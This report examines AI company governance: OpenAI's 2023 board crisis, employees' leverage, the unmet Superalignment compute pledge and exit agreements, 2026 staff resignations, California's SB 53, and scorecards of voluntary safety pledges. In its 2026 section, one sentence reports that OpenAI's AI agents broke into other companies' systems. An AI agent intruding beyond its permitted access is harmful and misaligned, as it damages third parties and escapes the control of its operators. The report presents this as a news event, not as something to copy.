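OpenAI's founders built their safety promise into the company's legal structure, so lawyers could not soften it just by rewording it. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. When it later needed investors' money, it created for-profit subsidiaries, but the charity's board kept control of them. If profit and safety ever conflicted, the decision would fall to directors who had no duty to make money for anyone.

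In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, in which the main participants gave depositions in 2025 and testified before a jury in 2026.

### What the directors controlled

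OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. The charter also states that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

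OpenAI's 2019 terms for investors and staff followed the same idea. The charity kept control and would receive any profits above a cap on investors' returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap limited investors less than it might seem to. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an internal email that she was not sure the cap was "terribly constraining".

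Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who can sue them or vote them out, but a charity has no shareholders. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the charity's purposes, and that normally only another director or the attorney general could sue to enforce those duties. A majority of directors could add or remove board members. *Non-profit motives*, an article published during the crisis, described the board as "answerable only to itself".

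The board had six directors. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders of the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019 but had no seat on the board. It could veto some decisions, because the partnership agreement required investors' approval, weighted by how much each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. GeekWire reports that the veto covered mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. So the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, but they probably could not have merged or dissolved OpenAI without its consent.

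### Five days

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he waited until several directors had left for other reasons and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly to Altman. At the request of the three independent directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew about them.

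On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*, their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, whom they had told the night before, as interim chief executive. She called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. By that night, Brockman, the head of research and a few other researchers had resigned. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees were saying they would follow.

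On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who came with him. That weekend the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes his deposition, in which he explained that he had changed sides "because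 I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

The staff also had money at risk. They had expected to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but during the crisis investors were pulling out and considering valuing the shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman negotiated his return while texting with Microsoft executives about who should sit on the new board. That night OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive, with a board of Bret Taylor, a software executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed.

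### How the balance of power shifted

| Party | When the board acted on 17 November | By the night of 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Power (legal control), legitimacy under the charter, and urgency | Legal control with little practical force; most staff rejected its decision |
| Altman | An urgent claim to his job, but no office | All three, with power lent by the staff and Microsoft |
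| Employees | Power they had never used together; legitimacy; no urgent claim | All three |
| Microsoft | Power through money and computing; legitimacy as a partner; no urgent claim | All three, though its part in choosing a charity's directors was open to challenge |
| Buyers of staff shares | Power to buy or walk away; no urgent claim | Power and urgency, but no recognised say in who ran OpenAI |
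| The public | A legitimate claim, which the board was supposed to represent | The same claim, with new representatives |

In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the employees and Microsoft began as dominant stakeholders, and the crisis made them definitive by adding urgency, much as Alpaslan and colleagues' account would predict. That account would not predict that the employees also became more powerful over the weekend, because Microsoft offered them jobs.

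The directors did not anticipate the employees' reaction. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Mitchell and colleagues described managers who misjudge a stakeholder's power, and the directors, who had legal authority over the managers, made the same mistake about employees.

### Why legal control was not enough

The board could appoint OpenAI's chief executive and decide what the company did with its property, including its models, but it could not make anyone work there. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the money it had committed, so Microsoft could also have put future funding in doubt.

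Any employee could have resigned without Microsoft's help, but would have given up unvested shares and had to find another job, probably apart from most of their colleagues. Microsoft's offer removed most of those drawbacks. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares, and nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI in total. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat more credible, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

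The offer also undermined the board's last resort, which was to let the company fail. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and said that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A charity founded to make AI safe could reasonably prefer having no company to having a dangerous one. But if OpenAI had failed, its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Microsoft had a duty to its shareholders and no charity controlling it.

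Nadella says he wanted to stop employees from scattering to competitors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him: "We wanted to hang on to the band". This ordinary commercial motive was enough to defeat the board, without any desire to make OpenAI less safe.

The directors still won concessions because nobody could replace them without their votes. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, at first, to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal.

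Microsoft had informal influence over the new board. In the texts, which GeekWire published with most of the names restored, Microsoft's executives objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Microsoft's president thought Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella said that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

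The episode probably also made dismissal a weaker deterrent. A chief executive now had reason to think it unlikely that a board would remove him and make the removal last.

### Why the staff sided with Altman

The simplest reading is that financial interests overrode OpenAI's mission. The day after Altman's return was agreed, Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won". Employees stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed, and Microsoft had a large investment to protect.

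But employees were promising to leave with Altman on the Friday night, before Microsoft made its offer. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion in vested shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them. A witness would say that whether or not it was true, but Sutskever had also put those shares at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

On the other reading, the board was at fault for not explaining itself. Employees had one sentence of explanation, and Nadella testified that he could not get a clear one from the directors either. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and said the board lacked experience. Lopatto (2026), reporting on Toner's testimony, noted that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side or consulted investors or customers.

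The need for secrecy explains part of this, since the directors feared that Altman would block the dismissal if he heard about it, but it does not explain their silence after Friday. They could then have published some of the evidence, although that might have exposed Murati, who had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots.

Both readings are probably partly right. Employees who stood to lose their savings, and had been given no explanation, had little reason to accept the board's decision. It's much harder to know what they would have done if the board had shown them strong evidence of a safety breach, because it never did. Microsoft could still have made the same offer, but some employees might have refused it.

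### Whether safety was the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Altman rejoined the board.

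McCauley's deposition complicates that finding. Heath reports that she confirmed six incidents that contributed to the decision to remove Altman. Three concerned the safety board that was supposed to review models before release. He had allegedly misrepresented that board's approval of three enhancements to GPT-4, failed to disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without its review, and wrongly said that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. McCauley also cited his "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board, his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, and his false account of what she had said about Toner.

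The directors thought they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, including about safety reviews. This is a safety problem in itself for a board that is supposed to enforce safety commitments, even though the directors do not seem to have thought that a particular model was about to cause a disaster. Toner said she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's release from social media, because she was used to the board "not being very informed".

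David Schizer, an expert on charity governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

It is less certain that it happened that way. Sutskever admitted that his information about GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati, that he had not checked it with the lawyer concerned, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through review. Murati did later testify that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports.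 The directors may well have been right about him, but they dismissed him before gathering the evidence to prove it to others.

### Whether a better design could hold

The Harvard Law Review chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call a company's gradual loss of its social aims "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but knows that their few shares will not decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore pollute first. The usual remedy is to shift power from shareholders to the board, as OpenAI did.

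*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protected OpenAI from ordinary shareholders but left it exposed to the people and companies that supplied its talent and computing, who had more power over it. Like many young companies, OpenAI could not afford to pay for these scarce resources entirely in cash, so it paid partly with a share of future profits. This created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as shareholders do but, unlike shareholders, can cripple the company by leaving. According to the chapter, Anthropic can expect the same pressure, despite the trust it set up to choose most of its directors.

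The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Later testimony, especially Toner's description of how Microsoft's offer changed the board's choices, supports the chapter's claims about leverage. Its claims about motives are weaker, since many employees seem to have been loyal to Altman or baffled by the board.

The chapter considers two kinds of remedy. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great influence over pay, and a board that had drifted from its safety commitments might judge the company too generously. Shares that vest after three years would also give researchers little reason to worry about harm their work might cause in ten.

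The company could instead pay people in cash and raise it by issuing unusual debt. One version does not have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals, and another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. But few investors want to buy such debt, and AI companies need enormous sums.

These remedies would mostly change what employees and suppliers want, and would do less to limit their power. Salaried researchers could still resign together, and a cloud company with no shares in its customer could still stop serving it. Using several cloud companies would have made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but would not have kept the staff. The chapter concludes that if people think AI is a serious threat, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

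The attorney general's right to enforce the charity's purposes was one part of OpenAI's structure that did not depend on the staff or on Microsoft. It was of little use in a five-day crisis, because an investigation takes months. It mattered much more when OpenAI set out to restructure and needed months of cooperation from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

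## What employees and the press have been able to enforce, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, current and recently departed OpenAI employees helped reporters expose two embarrassing facts about the company within a few days. According to staff, OpenAI had never come close to supplying the fifth of its computing power that it had promised to long-term safety research. It had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they ever criticised it. OpenAI dropped the exit terms within a week of the first report about them. But it disbanded the research team, and there is no sign that it ever supplied the promised computing power.

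### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, a long-time OpenAI researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman that November. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. Compute means processing capacity, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs.

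The wording gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. "To date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips. The announcement also did not say how the computing would be spread over the four years. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI also expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

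All six of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20%. Executives set its budget each quarter and routinely refused its requests for more. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while one said the team had been short from the start. The New Yorker later reported more precise figures, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work.

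Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25. It had not technically broken its promise yet, because more than three of the four years remained. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and promised more testing of models under development, which was not what he had asked for.

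Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, OpenAI made the promise partly because it needed these researchers, which gave them some bargaining power. They used that power to get an announcement, but they had no agreed measure of the 20% and no way to make executives provide it.

### The exit agreements

The news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide.

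Fortune (2024) reported that Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had signed the agreement only to keep his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave up his shares so that the agreement would not bind him. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, some of which Altman had reportedly signed.

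On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the terms from future paperwork and release former staff from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The message did not mention the occasional sales in which staff could cash in their shares. OpenAI controlled these sales, and Vox had reported that the company threatened to exclude people from them.

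The exit terms made it harder to find out whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments, although they were not a safety commitment themselves. Kahn's sources on the computing pledge refused to be named because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

### Why OpenAI gave way on the shares

The obvious explanation is cost. OpenAI said it had never used its power to cancel shares, so by giving it up the company lost only some former employees' silence. A fifth of its computing was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips to build or run products.

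Cost explains less as time passes, though. OpenAI's capacity has grown many times over since July 2023, so a fifth of what it had then would be a small part of what it has now. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the full amount and say it had kept its word. It may already have spent that much on safety research, but outsiders don't have the figures to check this.

That difficulty also helped OpenAI in 2024. Anyone could read the exit agreement and see what OpenAI was threatening to do. But to show that the company had broken its computing pledge, a critic needed internal budgets and an agreed way to calculate the 20%, and even the team had no such method.

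The two disclosures also mattered to different people. The exit terms threatened nearly everyone at OpenAI who owned shares, including engineers with no interest in safety research. These employees had shown six months earlier that they could leave together. Bloomberg reported that staff had been raising concerns since the Vox story. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, these employees were definitive stakeholders.

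The computing pledge was meant to protect the public, but only 25 researchers at OpenAI, about 3% of its 770 staff in November 2023, had a direct claim to the computing. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only one of them with enough influence to win arguments about computing. He did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement.

Two cases are too few to separate these causes. But if cost had been the only cause, OpenAI could have offered a cheap partial remedy, such as publishing how much computing its safety research received. The staff as a whole did not demand one. Press exposure therefore seems to work best when it reveals something that also harms employees, and few broken safety commitments do.

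Dropping the exit terms may still have made later disclosures easier. In June 2024 a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes one of them, Kokotajlo, as saying the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined its competitor Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about his part in OpenAI's practices, Fortune (2025) reported. Some of these people would probably have spoken anyway, as Kokotajlo did when it cost him his shares.

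### What staff asked for in 2026

By 2026 the best-known complaints from staff were about the speed of AI development rather than a particular promise. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

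Managers did not resist the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI also published a statement of support saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter was easy for executives to support because it did not require their companies to delay or disclose anything, so it is little evidence of whether staff can make a company do something it does not want to do. But the signatories had a good reason to address the government. If each company is hurrying because its rivals are, employees who persuade their own employer to slow down may only let another company take the lead.

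On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

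By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. Coxon had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares made him more credible. But he objected to the whole direction of the industry, so Anthropic could not have satisfied him by correcting one breach.

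David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October and called the company's culture "broken". He said that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then improving the safeguards as problems appear "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought the failures were growing as the models became more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

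OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had delayed a model over safety concerns. The delay came before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused it.

Five days after the essay, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had just made speeches to the UN Security Council "very similar" to his own, in which he said that AI development had to slow down. He did not think their companies were acting on what the two men had said. It is hard to trace any specific change at either company to Coxon, Robinson or Bengio. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents had already alarmed the companies' leaders, and would explain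 much of what they said that autumn.

### Whether to leave or stay

Bengio argues that employees should leave because safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and so does not slow the race enough. He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and invited his readers to join organisations like it.

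Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If so, a conscientious researcher at one company can't do much about it, while an outside evaluator can put pressure on all of them. But METR depends on what the companies let it see and can't order them to do anything.

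Employees who leave may also weaken the colleagues who stay. The Next Web lists several short-lived OpenAI safety teams. Superalignment closed after Leike and Sutskever left, and the AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. But the departures may be a result of the teams' weakness rather than its cause. Leike's team was short of computing power even while he was there to argue for it.

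Employees' bargaining power depends on whether the company needs them to ship products. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. OpenAI kept releasing models. Losing half of the engineers who train or run those models would have been much more disruptive. This is a problem for Bengio's advice, which is aimed at the people companies may find easiest to do without. If safety work sometimes gets in the way of shipping a model, as he says, companies might even move faster after those people left.

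The best evidence that safety-minded staff can change a decision is a case in which employees threatened to leave. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company. According to The New Yorker, they dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of causing a war. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan.

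In November 2023 OpenAI's staff made a specific demand and threatened to leave together, while they still worked there. A company has less reason to give way once someone has resigned, unless it thinks others will follow. The employees who left in 2026 resigned separately, and Coxon and Robinson set no terms for staying. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, also resigned alone in March, over the company's Pentagon contract. A joint threat over a safety commitment would be harder to organise than the one in 2023, when Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

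Employees who own shares in their company have more to lose by making such a threat. Guggenheim (2026), writing in *AI & Tech Brief* in July, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. Employees who force their company to delay a model may reduce the value of their own shares, and this conflict continues after they leave if they keep their vested shares. Wealth can also make people more independent, since someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. The pressure is probably greatest on employees with large holdings they can't yet sell, as many OpenAI staff had while the company prepared to go public.

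### What California's whistleblower law protects

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, gives some protection to AI company employees who want to report a problem and keep their jobs. The law, which also requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks, covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Companies may not punish these employees for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one.

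The law protects an employee who reports that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to prove it. They can take it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

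Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to give a report to an officer or director accused in it. A channel like this might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they believed Altman was misinforming them about safety reviews.

Critics think the law covers too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text leaves out contractors, and also most engineers, because risk is not part of their job. Robinson might have qualified, since he wrote safety reports. Coxon probably would not have, because he researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Employees who don't qualify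 still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to the government or a manager. That would include a report that the company had violated SB 53, but not a warning about something dangerous and legal.

OpenAI made its computing pledge in an announcement, and no statute required the company to keep it. SB 53 would probably not have protected a researcher who reported a shortage of chips for long-term research to the attorney general, because the shortage would be hard to present as a specific danger. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists, which is how the public learned about both the pledge and the exit agreements. Leaks remain risky for employees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to reports cited by Bot Mutiny.

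## Pledges made to governments: the White House in 2023, Seoul in 2024, the White House again in 2026

The leading AI companies have also made safety pledges to governments, which have much more power over them than employees or the press do. The companies made these pledges at the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. All three pledges were voluntary, and none came with a penalty for breaking it.

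### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. Before releasing a model, they would have their own staff and outside experts try to make it do dangerous things, which the industry calls red-teaming. They would share information about dangers with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

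The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models lagged behind GPT-4 had promised very little about those models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and several more joined later. The group was more international than the White House signatories, with Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. It also included xAI, which had not signed the White House pledge. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised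 not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own limit and would itself judge whether a model had crossed it.

Neither pledge put anyone in charge of checking compliance. The White House and the governments at the summits could ask the companies about their progress, but nobody had to tell the public whether the companies had kept their promises. Academics and non-profits eventually tried to find out.

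### Scoring the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the pledge. For example, the commitment on protecting model weights became three indicators: whether the company stored the weights securely, whether it limited access to staff who needed it, and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats.

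The researchers then looked for evidence only in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got one point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole group resolved the disagreements. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's wording, since it is hard to say what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

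The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the pledge. If they are right, a high score may mean that a company promised what it was already doing. The study has no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show how much the pledge changed any company's behaviour.

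The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's detailed table puts the average at 23%, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.) Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, though the table also credits Palantir with one. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

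By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others and still scored zero on them. For example, a company that secures its model weights well may not describe its defences in detail, because doing so could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption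 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So the 53% is closer to the share of the pledge that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own accounts, 17 months after the first of them signed, than to a rate of compliance. That is still a poor result for a public pledge meant to earn public trust. Enforcement starts with someone learning of a breach, and outsiders could not tell whether companies had breached about half of this pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show compliance, and that companies publish it, perhaps six months after signing. They also recommend fitting commitments to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a company that trains few models to guard its weights.

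### Scoring the frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul pledge was easier to check in one respect, because a company either had published a safety framework or had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies. Six others that had signed, including Mistral AI, Inflection and Zhipu, had published none, which was a clear breach of their voluntary pledge.

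The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and decides how much it will accept, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

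Eight companies have scores in both studies:

| Company | White House pledge: indicators met by end of 2024 | Seoul pledge: score of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The first column compares what companies disclosed with what they had promised, while the second compares what they promised with what a mature industry would promise. A company could publish a framework that scores 8% and still have met its Seoul commitment to publish one. The companies rank in much the same order in both columns, though this may partly reflect which companies write the most thorough documents.

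Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So the companies could have promised much more using only existing practices. One reason for caution about the ranking is that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score.

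The more serious finding is that the companies' frameworks are vague. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which was the core of their Seoul pledge. Several measured the risk from their models against what competitors had already released, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could do the same without breaking any promise. Critics therefore have very little basis for accusing a company of breaching such a framework.

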